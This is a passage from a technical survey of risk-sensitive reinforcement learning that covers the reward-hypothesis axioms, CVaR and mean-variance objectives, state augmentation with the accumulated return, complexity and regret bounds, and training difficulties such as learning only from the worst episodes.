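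But people also violate the independence axiom. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) cites the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between two lotteries change when an outcome common to both changes. Bowling and colleagues argue that how people behave is separate from what goals they can rationally state. They may be right, but a designer still has to achieve a good CVaR if a regulator asks for one.

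### An extra axiom about time

The four axioms guarantee a utility for each complete history, but that utility may depend on the history in any way at all. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A over histories with one extra step t placed in front. In terms of utility, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

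An extra first step may shrink the difference between two futures, but only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that does not depend on which futures they are. Taking B to be the empty history, with utility 0, and writing r(t) for the utility of t alone gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms exactly when they can be expressed as a return made up of the next reward and a discounted remainder, where the discount may vary from step to step. They define these preferences over histories without reference to any environment, so a reward that expresses them works in every environment.

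The goal of reaching 6 in the two-payment example satisfies the first four axioms but violates the fifth. On their own, payments of 0 and 2 both miss the target, so their utilities differ by 0. After a payment of 4, adding 2 reaches the target and adding 0 does not, so the difference is 1, which is not a multiple of 0. Recording the accumulated return solves this problem.

### The converse of Theorem 20

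Theorem 20 of Ávila Pires and colleagues gives the telescoping reward for expected utilities that meet the discounting condition. Its converse rules out an exact reduction for any objective that is not an expected utility or does not meet that condition. The reward can depend on the stock in any way, but it must rank policies correctly for any transition probabilities the environment might have.

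Suppose such a reward exists, and fix the starting stock. Each sequence of payments determines a total of new rewards. Sequences with the same return must have the same total, because the objective does not distinguish them. A policy's value is therefore the average of some function of its return, so the reward ranks policies by expected utility. Every expected-utility ranking satisfies the independence axiom, but CVaR's ranking violates it, so no such reward can match CVaR.

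The discounting condition comes from the case where an agent has a stock of 0 and receives a reward of 0. Its stock stays at 0, but a later return of x counts for only γx from the start. The condition therefore requires the value of γx to equal a fixed first reward plus α times the value of x.

In tasks of bounded length, a designer can avoid this part of the limit by also recording the discount weight. Adding variables can't remove the other part, because even a reward that depends on the whole history is still averaged over histories.

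### Maxima of expected utilities

An agent can still find the best CVaR policy because the converse concerns rankings, and finding the best policy is a smaller task. The method extends to any objective that has the form

J(π) = max over θ of E[f_θ(G)]

where θ is one or more numbers and G is the return under policy π. As with CVaR, the order of the two maximizations doesn't matter, so

max over π of J(π) = max over θ of { max over π of E[f_θ(G)] }

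The augmented state makes it possible to solve the inner problem for each θ, and an outer search then finds the best θ. The resulting policy is optimal for J because its J is at least the value found, and no policy's J can exceed that value. CVaR has this form, with θ = η and f_η(x) = η − (η−x)+/α.

Wang and colleagues prove the result for optimized certainty equivalents, in which f_b(x) = b + u(x − b) for a fixed function u. These include CVaR, weighted mixtures of the mean and CVaR, and entropic risk. Entropic risk doesn't need the search because it ranks policies exactly as exponential utility does.

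The mean minus λ times the variance also qualifies. Adding the outer term from Bisi and colleagues' version to its inner utility gives f_η(x) = x − λ(x − η)². For the two-payment example with λ = 0.1:

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe always | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Risky always | 5 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Safe after 0, Risky after 4 | 4.5 | 10.75 | 3.425 |
| Risky after 0, Safe after 4 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 3.825 |

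The best policy again depends on what the coin paid. Solving the inner problem with η set to 4.5, the best policy's mean return, gives this policy. After a payment of 0, it chooses Risky, which has an expected utility of 1.875, compared with 1.375 for Safe. After a payment of 4, it chooses Safe, which has an expected utility of 5.775, compared with 5.475 for Risky.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call η the "pseudo mean". Their algorithm sets η to the current policy's mean return, solves the inner problem, and repeats. In the two-payment example, it reaches the best policy in one round from any of the four starting policies. In general, Xia and Yu prove only that it reaches a local optimum after finitely many rounds. They give a sufficient condition for that optimum to be global, and a standard portfolio problem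 satisfies it. In their experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for portfolios and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* points out that optimizing the mean-variance objective can lead to counterintuitive policies. With λ = 1, a sure 0 scores 0, while an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 5 − 25 = −20. The sure 0 therefore scores higher, even though the gamble can never do worse. Wang and colleagues list a version of mean-variance with a utility that stays flat after its peak. This fixes the problem (the gamble then scores 0.25), but it equals the true mean-variance objective only if no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ).

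### When the best policy has to randomise

Some goals cannot be written as a maximum of expected utilities. If J has this form, tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies scores at most the average of their scores. A goal under which the coin toss scores above that average therefore does not have this form.

The average over the *best* fraction α of outcomes is one goal that stays out of reach. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest it for scientific search problems, where an occasional brilliant result is valuable and bad attempts do no harm. Let α be 1/2, and suppose the agent can choose a sure 1 or a gamble that gives 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Either option alone scores 1. An agent that randomly takes the sure 1 a third of the time gets 2 with probability 1/6, 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 with probability 1/2, so its best half averages 4/3.

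The formula for this goal has a minimum over η where the CVaR formula has a maximum:

min over η of { η + E[(G − η)+]/α }

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the designer can still swap the order of the two optimizations if policies can randomise. In the example, the best η is 2/3, where both options have the same value, so solving the inner problem doesn't determine how often the agent should take each one.

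Limits on averages cause the same difficulty. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes the average of one reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above some level. Bowling and colleagues give an example that reduces to two courses of action. The first earns 1 but scores −1 on the second reward, whose average must not be negative. The other earns 0 and scores 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 1/2 on average and just meets the limit, which the first alone would break.

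This goal violates the independence axiom. The coin toss beats the forbidden action, but mixing each equally with the permitted action reverses the order. The mixture with the forbidden action meets the limit and earns 1/2, while the mixture with the coin toss earns 1/4. Recording the second reward within a run doesn't help, because the limit applies to the average across runs.

### Never ending below zero

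Ávila Pires and colleagues also consider a goal under which any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable. A policy scores 1 if its return is certain to be at least 0, and 0 otherwise. This goal cannot be expressed as an expected utility. An expected utility that ranks a sure 1 above a sure −1 would keep that ranking after each is mixed equally with a sure −1, but here both mixtures score 0.

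A best policy is still easy to find by maximizing P(G ≥ 0) or minimizing the expected shortfall below 0. Either method finds an acceptable policy whenever one exists. If none exists, all policies tie under the goal, so any choice is optimal. But neither substitute gives the same ranking as the goal, because a 1% chance of a negative return is as bad as a 50% chance under the goal and not under the substitutes.

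The problem becomes harder when the agent should also earn as much as possible. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) study a case where the agent must also keep its total safety cost within a budget on every run. They argue that a 99% chance of landing a plane safely may not be good enough. They add the remaining budget to the agent's state and make the task cost infinite once the budget is overspent. Standard algorithms can't work with infinite costs, so in practice the method uses a large finite penalty n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows.

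A penalty can also produce exactly the right policy, but how large it must be depends on the environment. Suppose the agent in the two-payment example starts 2 in debt, so it must collect at least 2 to avoid ending below zero. The best permitted policy is to choose Safe after 0 and Risky after 4. With a penalty of n for ending below zero, Risky after a payment of 0 is worth 3 − n/2 on average, against 2 for Safe, so any n above 2 is enough. But if Risky fails only once in a thousand tries, its average payment is 5.994 and the penalty must exceed 3,994. No finite penalty works in every environment, because the agent will accept the risk if the failure rate is low enough.

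### Does augmentation repair the variance example?

Bowling and colleagues apply their axioms to a goal that penalizes variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, which no Markov policy can do. They attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and say that augmenting the state overcomes it.

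That diagnosis is incomplete, because the penalty also breaks independence. With λ = 3, a sure 1 beats a sure 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 turns the first into an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the second still scores 0, so the order reverses. This happens for every λ above 2, which is exactly the range in which the example requires memory.

The consequences already appear in the example's own environment:

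| How the agent chooses the second reward | Returns | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the first reward | always 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2, with equal chance | 0.75 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1, with equal chance | −0.25 |
| By a fair coin | 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 | −0.5 |

Under any reward on any state, choosing by a fair coin has a value exactly halfway between those of always choosing 1 and always choosing 0, but here it scores below both. Augmentation therefore cannot recover the ordering of policies, even in this small environment. It does recover the best policy, because with η = 1 the utility x − 3(x − 1)² makes choosing the opposite optimal.

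### A reward that depends on the environment

CVaR has the same limitation. In the two-payment example, the reward built from η = 6 gives "Safe after 0, Risky after 4" a lower expected reward than "Safe always", although the two policies have equal CVaR. This confirms Skalse and Abate's concern about ranking imperfect policies. If an agent stops learning early, the policy with the higher expected reward may not have the higher CVaR.

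The reward also fails to carry over to new environments. Suppose the first payment is always 0 and nothing else changes. With η still at 6, the agent chooses Risky, which has a CVaR of 0 at level 1/2, although Safe has a CVaR of 2. The designer would have to search again to find η = 2. The reward √C′ − √C is correct in both environments because the square-root utility is fixed in advance.

Part of the problem is therefore solved when the reward is chosen. One remedy is to have the agent name a level η before the episode begins. It receives η as an immediate reward and, at the end, loses 1/α for each unit by which its return falls short of η. Its expected total is then the expression inside the CVaR formula. The same rule works in both environments. In the original example, the agent's best choice is to name 6, for an expected total of 3. When the first payment is always 0, its best choice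 is to name 2 and take Safe, for a total of 2. One of Wang and colleagues' algorithms similarly uses its current value estimates to pick the starting budget in each round.

This is consistent with the converse of Theorem 20, which compares policies from a given starting stock. Here the agent chooses the starting stock, and the reward ranks pairs of a policy and a level. A good policy with a badly chosen level can score poorly, so the ranking matches CVaR's ordering of policies only if each policy is paired with its own best level.

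### Is augmentation trivial?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that augmentation wins by changing the question. If the state contains the whole history h, any utility becomes a reward at once: pay the agent

u(h followed by t) − u(h)

for each new step t. Bowling and colleagues point this out themselves and say that the reward hypothesis then holds "trivially". The telescoping reward is the same formula with the accumulated return in place of the history.

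The objection is strong if "express" means only that some reward makes the best CVaR policy optimal. That shows very little, since a designer who already knew the policy could construct such a reward by penalizing every departure from it. The shortfall reward is more useful because the designer knows its form in advance and needs to find only one number.

Defenders can also point out that the agent has little to remember. Bowling and colleagues note that a reward based on the full history requires complete memory and may be impossible for a bounded agent to compute. Wang and colleagues compare their method with one that learns policies over whole histories. Both converge to the best policy, but they argue that the history-based method can require a lot of data, computation and memory because it ignores the Markov structure of the problem. Their own method adds one number, and the agent already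 knows how that number changes, so it has nothing new to learn about the environment.

One number is enough only when the goal depends on the return alone. An investor who wants to limit the largest fall from a previous peak must record the peak as well as the current total. Bowling and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the designer's state include a finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed number of memory settings and updates its setting at each step. The amount of memory needed depends on the goal. Expected utilities of an undiscounted return need very little, but no amount is enough for CVaR's policy ordering, so augmentation can't make every goal expressible.

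## How much do planning and learning cost on the larger state?

Recording the accumulated return adds only one number to the state, but a table-based planner needs a separate entry for every value that number can take. The table stays manageable when rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, but it can double in size at every step when they are fractional or discounted. Learning from experience is less affected because the agent already knows how the added number changes. It mostly needs extra data about rare bad outcomes.

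### Counting the states

If every reward is a whole number from 0 to R and an episode lasts T steps, the total is a whole number from 0 to TR, so it takes at most TR + 1 values. A task with 100 states, 50 steps and rewards of up to 10 has at most 501 totals, and therefore at most 50,100 augmented states. Many tasks need fewer augmented states than this bound. In the two-payment example, the bound is 13 totals, but only 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10 can occur, and only 0 and 4 can occur at the decision state.

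Some goals allow an even smaller table. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) studies agents that must keep their total cost within a budget, and points out that a planner need not distinguish between costs above the budget. Similarly, if the goal is to reach a target return and rewards are never negative, every total at or above the target can share one entry, because success is already certain.

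Discounting can greatly increase the number of possible totals, even when rewards are whole numbers. If each step's reward is 0 or 1, 20 steps give 21 possible totals without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, 20 steps give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and 50 steps give about 10¹⁵, because no two sequences of zeros and ones have the same discounted sum. (If two sequences tied, 9/10 would be a root of a nonzero polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and such a polynomial has no fractional roots.)

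When a goal needs several running totals, such as the separate totals for food and water mentioned earlier, the numbers of values they can take multiply. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) plan for a taxi that should serve several queues of passengers fairly, and they keep one total per queue. If each total can take 100 values, two queues allow 10,000 combinations and five allow 10 billion. Their planner ran about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than on a CPU, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of queues.

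### Rounding the rewards

When there are too many totals to list, a planner can round the rewards. Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, round every reward up to a multiple of a grid width Δ and plan with the rounded rewards. The agent then rounds each reward it receives in the same way to track its place in the plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the table needs about T/Δ values for each original state.

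Rounding changes each reward by less than Δ, so the return changes by less than TΔ. Every quantile of the return therefore changes by at most TΔ, and so does CVaR, which is an average of quantiles. The proof by Bastani and colleagues gives this bound on the loss, although their theorem as printed omits the factor T. To keep the loss below ε, the planner can set Δ = ε/T, which gives about T²/ε values. With 100 steps, a return of up to 100, and a loss of at most 0.5, that is 20,000 values.

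Rounding is a bigger problem for threshold goals, because a tiny change in the return can turn success into failure. In *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor round rewards down and prove that the resulting policy reaches a target v at least as often as any policy reaches v + TΔ. Because the comparison uses this higher target, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the policy's probability of reaching v can fall below the best achievable probability.

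The two-payment example shows why. With a target of 6 and a grid width of 0.3, the planner rounds 4 down to 3.9 and 2 down to 1.8, and leaves 6 unchanged. Choosing Safe after a payment of 4 then appears to give a total of 5.7, which misses the target, so the planner chooses Risky in both cases. As a result, the agent succeeds half the time instead of three quarters. A grid width of 0.0003 causes the same mistake because 4 and 2 still round down. Lowering the planner's target by TΔ corrects this. At a width of 0.3, the target becomes 5.4, and the planner finds the right policy.

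### Rounding with a discount

With discounting, the agent divides its stock by γ at every step, which inflates it. At γ = 0.997, a thousand divisions multiply the stock by 1/0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 20.

For CVaR, the planner can cap this growth without any loss in performance. Muni and colleagues prove that the stock never needs to go beyond ±r/(1−γ), where r is the size of the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.997 and r = 1, the limit is about 333. An agent that is behind by more than this cannot close the gap, so it should maximize its expected return whatever the gap's exact size. An agent that is ahead by more than this cannot fall short, so all its actions are equally good.

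Within these limits they round the stock to a grid of width Δ, and show that the loss in CVaR at level α is at most

γΔ / ((1−γ)α)

Changing the stock by Δ changes the expected shortfall by at most Δ. The stock is rounded again at every step, but discounting shrinks later errors, so together they contribute at most γΔ + γ²Δ + … = γΔ/(1−γ). The CVaR formula then divides the shortfall, including this error, by α. The proof assumes that rewards are never positive. In a task without an end, a designer can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward.

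The grid has to become much finer as γ approaches 1. For rewards between −1 and 0, α = 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.1, the bound requires about 36,000 grid points at γ = 0.9 and about 4 million at γ = 0.99. The factor 1/α seems avoidable, though. Rounding the stock down by Δ is equivalent to lowering the latest reward by γΔ, so all the rounding lowers the return by at most γΔ/(1−γ), and CVaR falls by no more than that. By this argument, 1,800 and 200,000 points, respectively, would be enough.

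Even that may be pessimistic in practice. As in quantile Q-learning, rounding down and rounding up give a lower and an upper bound, so the actual error can't exceed the gap between them. In a small grid world where a robot had to avoid craters, Muni and colleagues found that this gap vanished as they rounded to a finer set of points. They used 5,000 points for their main experiments.

### Could a cleverer method avoid the table?

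In theoretical terms, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the number of digits needed to write the problem down. Maximizing an expected return meets this standard. Building the table of totals does not, because a reward of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write but can create a million totals, and one more digit makes the table ten times larger. The table's size is polynomial in the rewards themselves but exponential in their number of digits, so computer scientists call the method pseudo-polynomial.

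Xu and Mannor show that a fully efficient method for threshold goals is unlikely to exist. For tasks of fixed length, it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy reaches a target with at least a given probability. An efficient method for this problem would therefore give efficient methods for a large family of other problems, none of which has a known efficient method.

Their proof turns a classic puzzle, the knapsack problem, into a decision process. The puzzle is to choose items whose total value is at least V and whose total weight is at most W. The agent considers the items one at a time:

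- If it skips an item, it earns nothing and moves on.
- If it takes an item of value v and weight w, it earns v but survives with probability only 2⁻ʷ. Otherwise it suffers a loss too large to recover from.

The probability of surviving to the end is 2 to the power of minus the total weight taken. Some policy therefore reaches V with probability at least 2⁻ᵂ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An agent that is still alive always has the same total reward at a given item, so remembering that total doesn't help. The problem is just as hard for Markov policies, so the difficulty comes from the goal itself, not from recording past rewards.

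One weakness of this proof is that it needs a compact notation for tiny probabilities. Written as an ordinary fraction, 2⁻ʷ has a length proportional to w, and the knapsack problem is easy when the weights are that small. Haase and Kiefer use ordinary fractions and obtain stronger results, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the notation. Their processes have non-negative whole-number costs and are certain to end, and the question is whether the total cost meets a budget condition with at least a given probability:

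| | No state can repeat | States can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| No choices to make | PP-complete | in PSPACE |
| The agent chooses actions | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PP, PSPACE and EXP are increasingly broad classes of problems, and all of them contain NP. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class. EXP contains every problem solvable in exponential time, and its hardest problems provably can't be solved in polynomial time. So no method can be efficient in every case for processes with choices and repeating states, whether or not P equals NP.

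The top row of the table covers processes in which the agent makes no decisions, and it shows that even evaluating a known policy can be hard. Suppose 50 coins each pay a different large amount or nothing. Computing the expected total takes 50 additions, but finding the probability that the total reaches a target can require counting how many of the roughly 10¹⁵ subsets of coins reach it.

CVaR inherits this difficulty. For a whole-number return G and a whole number k, raising the level from k to k + 1 increases the shortfall by 1 if G is at most k and otherwise leaves it at zero. Therefore

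E[(k+1−G)+] − E[(k−G)+] = P(G ≤ k)

An efficient, exact algorithm for expected shortfalls would also give an efficient way to compute threshold probabilities. Quantiles are no easier to compute. Haase and Kiefer show that finding a quantile takes only polynomially many threshold tests, so the search over targets adds little computation beyond the tests.

Mean-variance goals are also hard to optimize. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* considers fixed-length tasks in which the agent maximizes the mean return while keeping the variance below a limit. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in some versions of the problem and strongly NP-hard in others. A strongly NP-hard problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for one would imply that P equals NP. The paper also gives exact and approximate pseudo-polynomial algorithms. In 2025,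 Xia and Yu wrote that there was still no efficient approach for the mean and variance of accumulated rewards over a fixed horizon.

For threshold goals and CVaR, these results matter less in practice because they concern exact answers when rewards have many digits. If a small error in the return or the target is acceptable, a planner can round the rewards and use about T²/ε totals, however many digits the original rewards had.

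### What the agent has to learn

So far the planner has known the transition probabilities. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate them, but the accumulated return doesn't affect where an action leads, so a table 501 times larger doesn't require 501 times as much experience. In the task with 100 states, four actions per state would give 400 sets of transition probabilities to estimate, and the same 400 apply at every total.

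Wang and colleagues, whose 2023 paper restated the budget method for rewards, use this fact in their learning algorithm. The agent explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. In the simpler version of the algorithm, the bonus depends on how often the agent has tried the action in the original state, whatever its budget was at the time. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the distribution of rewards. If it doesn't, it must learn the whole distribution, whereas an agent that maximizes expected return needs only the average. Bastani and colleagues estimate the distribution and say this step makes their bound looser, though they think a more careful analysis could remove the extra looseness.

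Because the rule for updating the stock is known, an agent can also reuse its experience. After each real step, the Q-learning algorithm of Muni and colleagues calculates what the next stock would have been for every starting stock on the grid and updates all of those entries, so a grid of 5,000 points gives 5,000 updates per step. Their proof of convergence requires the agent to keep trying every action in every original state, but not at every level of stock.

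A more recent result shows that the added coordinate can take billions of values without slowing the rate of learning. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study an agent that runs indefinitely and must keep the long-run average of a second signal above a limit. They add the accumulated violation of this limit to the state and use a telescoping reward that penalizes increases in it. Over N steps, the new coordinate can take about 4N^1.5 values, which is 4 billion for a million steps. The agent's total loss of reward and total violation still grow only as √N, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate, but computation grows as N^2.5. Unlike in the CVaR problem, the limit applies to an average, but here too the agent has to estimate only the original transitions.

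### The price of a rare tail

Learning with a risk-averse objective requires more data because the relevant outcomes are rare. If the objective depends on the worst 5% of outcomes, only about 50 of 1,000 episodes are relevant.

Telling two slot machines apart takes about 1/(αg²) plays when their CVaRs differ by g, compared with about 1/g² when their means differ by g. For example, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.95, another pays 1 with probability 0.955, and both otherwise pay nothing. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes from the first machine are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. The second pays nothing only 4.5% of the time, so its CVaR is 0.005/0.05, or 0.1. To find the better machine, the agent must distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 4.5%, which takes on the order of 2,000 plays.

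Wang and colleagues build their lower bound from machines like these. They measure regret, which is the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy the agent used, added up over K episodes. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For any α below 1/2 and any learning algorithm, there is an environment in which the expected regret is at least a constant times

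√(SAK/α)

once K is large enough. Expected return has the same bound without α. At α = 0.05, regret is therefore about 4.5 times higher in the worst case, and reaching a given accuracy takes about 20 times as many episodes. The environments in the proof pay only at the last step, so each sequence of actions works like one lever on an enormous slot machine.

Their algorithm comes close to this limit. Its regret grows at most as √(SAK)/α, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as K grows. Bastani and colleagues proved the first such bound, which is larger by a factor of S√T, or about 700 for 100 states and 50 steps. But that earlier result covers a wider range of goals, including other weighted averages of quantiles.

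The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √(1/α). Wang and colleagues close this gap under the extra assumption that, for every policy and starting budget, the return varies continuously, with a probability density that never falls below some positive level. This helps the agent locate the quantile at which the tail begins, which can otherwise be impossible. For a fair coin flip with a return of 0 or 1, the lower median is 0, but the median of a sample is equally likely to be 0 or 1 however large the sample is.

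Tasks with whole-number rewards, including the two-payment example, never satisfy the assumption, so the small table and the better regret bound are available in different kinds of task. Wang and colleagues left open whether the assumption is necessary, though they achieved the optimal rate without it for slot machines. An agent can also have a good CVaR without knowing the exact quantile.

The algorithm also has to plan again before every episode. On a grid of width Δ, planning goes through every pair of a budget and a reward, so the computing time per episode grows as 1/Δ². For K episodes, the suggested width is 1/√K, which keeps the extra regret from rounding proportional to √K. The total computing time then grows as K².

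Bastani and colleagues tested their own algorithm on a frozen lake with four paths, where the paths with higher rewards carried a higher risk of falling through the ice. At α = 0.33, it settled on the best policy within 40 episodes. Neither a standard algorithm that maximized expected return nor one that pursued the CVaR goal without deliberately exploring ever did. Learning was slower at smaller α, as the theory predicts for rarer tails. But the rewards came only at the end of each path, so the agent had no accumulated return to track, and the experiment doesn't test how much harder the added coordinate makes planning and learning.

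### When the original state is already too large

All these regret bounds grow with the number of original states, so they are of no use for a robot with a camera, which may never see the same image twice. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) removes this dependence by assuming that each pair of a state and an action has a list of d features, each next state has a list of d weights, and the transition probability is the sum of their products. The agent doesn't know the features in advance, but it has a set of candidates that includes the right ones.

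Under this assumption, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best CVaR is at most of the order of

T⁷A²d⁴ / (α²ε²)

up to logarithmic factors, however many states there are. The planner rounds rewards to a grid, as before, and its running time depends on d instead of the number of states. It also relies on a subroutine that finds the candidate features that best fit the data, which may itself be hard to compute.

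The bound on the number of episodes is polynomial but far too large to guide practice. For 10 steps, four actions, 10 features, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it is about 6 × 10¹⁶ episodes. Most of this comes from the episode length T, which is raised to the seventh power. Doubling T makes the bound 128 times larger, while halving α makes it four times larger.

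## What goes wrong in training, and what has been tried?

A table of budgets is impractical in large environments, so researchers train neural networks instead, but CVaR has proved difficult to train on. Bäuerle and Ott's construction gives the agent no reward until the episode ends. The most popular alternative trains the agent only on the worst episodes, which can leave it with nothing to learn from. Giving a reward at every step based on the change in the shortfall helps with both problems. Language models have less need for an added record, because their state already contains everything they have written.

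### A reward that never arrives

In Bäuerle and Ott's construction, the agent receives no reward until the end of the task, when it is penalized for its whole shortfall. If the task takes a hundred actions, the agent has to work out which of them mattered from that one number. If the task never ends, the agent never receives any reward signal.

Muni and colleagues show what this does to the Bellman equation. Let z be the agent's stock, which starts at −η. With no reward along the way, the equation is

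V(s, z) = maxₐ γ E[ V(s′, (r + z)/γ) ]

The correct solution to the equation is minus the smallest expected shortfall, but V = 0 everywhere also satisfies it. A planner that starts from a table of zeros, a common choice, computes γ · 0 = 0 for every entry in every round, so it always rates all actions equally. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution. The correct solution is unbounded because an agent that starts deeper in debt ends with a larger shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee holds only if the planner starts from a function with the right shape, and it is unclear how to constrain a neural network to that shape.

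Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

(−z)+ − (−z − r)+

This is the telescoping reward with f(x) = min(x, 0). It is also the budget reward (b)+ − (b′)+ from the section on CVaR, with b = −z, so Theorem 20 of Ávila Pires and colleagues already covers it. The analysis of the resulting Bellman equation is new. The new reward is never larger in size than the original reward r, so the values stay between −r_max/(1−γ) and r_max/(1−γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. The update is also a contraction. If a planner applies it to two value functions, the rewards cancel and the largest gap between the functions shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9, a hundred updates reduce any starting error to less than 0.003% of its original size, so the planner can start from any bounded value function, such as all zeros.

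Their worked example uses γ = 0.5 and a starting stock of 0:

| Step | Original reward | Stock before the reward | Reward under Bäuerle and Ott | Per-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | −2, then −4, −8, … | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns nothing at step 0 because there is no shortfall to fill, but the original reward at that step builds a surplus, so the penalty for losing 3 at step 1 is only 1. The discounted sum of the last column is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The original rewards have the same discounted sum, 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so the per-step rewards add up to the right shortfall.

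Muni and colleagues tested their Q-learning algorithm on the crater world mentioned earlier, a 4-by-5 grid. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for a crater cell, the discount is 0.9, and the robot moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. They trained the algorithm for 75,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds, then ran 10,000 test episodes at each of about a dozen risk levels. The learned values settled after about 50,000 training iterations. At low α, the agents had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral agent and entered fewer craters. Q-learning closely matched exact planning at most risk levels, but it was less reliable for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best policy switches from a corridor beside the craters to a longer, safer route.

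These tests show that the algorithm works on a small table. Muni and colleagues compared their algorithms with each other and with a risk-neutral policy, but not with training on the end-of-episode reward, so the tests don't measure how much the per-step reward speeds up learning. The per-step reward can also come late. When all rewards are negative, the agent starts with a positive stock, and its new reward is zero until its losses use up that stock. In the crater world, an agent that starts with a stock of 5 and avoids the craters gets no feedback for its first six steps.

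The discount factor γ is also hard to choose. Moghimi and colleagues point out that a factor well below 1 can leave the agent's actions with almost no influence on the return over long periods, while a factor close to 1 makes the learning updates noisy and training unstable. At γ = 0.9, a reward at step 50 counts for about 0.5% of its undiscounted value.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

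Many researchers avoid value functions and use a policy gradient method, which runs the current policy many times and then makes the actions from better episodes more likely. Tamar and colleagues adapted this to CVaR in 2015. Their method runs N episodes, finds the α-quantile q of the returns, and discards every episode with a return above q. It weights each remaining episode by R − q, where R is the episode's return, so the further R falls below q, the more strongly the update reduces the probability of that episode's actions.

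At α = 0.05, the method discards 95% of its data. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a worse problem, which they call blindness to success. The method discards high-return episodes whether the agent was lucky or acted well, so the agent may never learn from the good actions it tries.

Learning can stop completely if many episodes share the same lowest return. Suppose a quarter of all episodes end in the same failure and α is 0.05. Every episode that the method keeps then has a return of exactly q, so all the weights are zero and the policy doesn't change. The next batch comes from the same policy and will almost certainly have the same defect. To escape, the agent needs a batch in which fewer than 5% of the episodes fail, although 25% fail on average. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of episodes share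 the lowest return, the chance of this happening at any point in n batches is at most

n · e^(−2N(β−α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch and a million batches, this is less than one in ten million.

They demonstrate the problem in a maze where the agent earns 16 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, for up to 32 steps. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present one time in five and imposes a random penalty that averages 32. The penalty therefore averages 6.4 per crossing, and the short path still has a higher expected return than the long one. The worst 5% of crossings are the quarter of guarded runs with the largest penalties, which average about 76, so the long path is clearly better for CVaR at level 0.05.

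The standard CVaR method never learned to take the long path. During training the agent took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent spent all of the worst episodes wandering without meeting the guard or reaching the goal, and scored exactly −32 in each.

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. "Soft risk" starts training with α at 1, so the agent learns from every episode, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. A sampler also makes dangerous conditions more common, for example by raising the guard's charges. The algorithm reweights the episodes to correct for this change. The sampler adapts to whatever conditions currently give the agent its worst returns, but a fifth of the episodes still use the original conditions, in case the dangers change as the agent improves.

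In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when soft risk and the sampler were used together. With soft risk alone, it learned the short path, because early training favoured the mean and the agent never gave that path up. With the sampler alone, it stayed blind to the long path. In a driving task at α = 0.01, the agent had to follow an erratic car that had about a 4% chance per run of braking hard at least once. The full method cut the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines and avoided the rare collisions, while the standard CVaR method scored worse on CVaR than an agent trained only on the mean. In a third task, managing servers, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while the full method kept five and added more when demand jumped.

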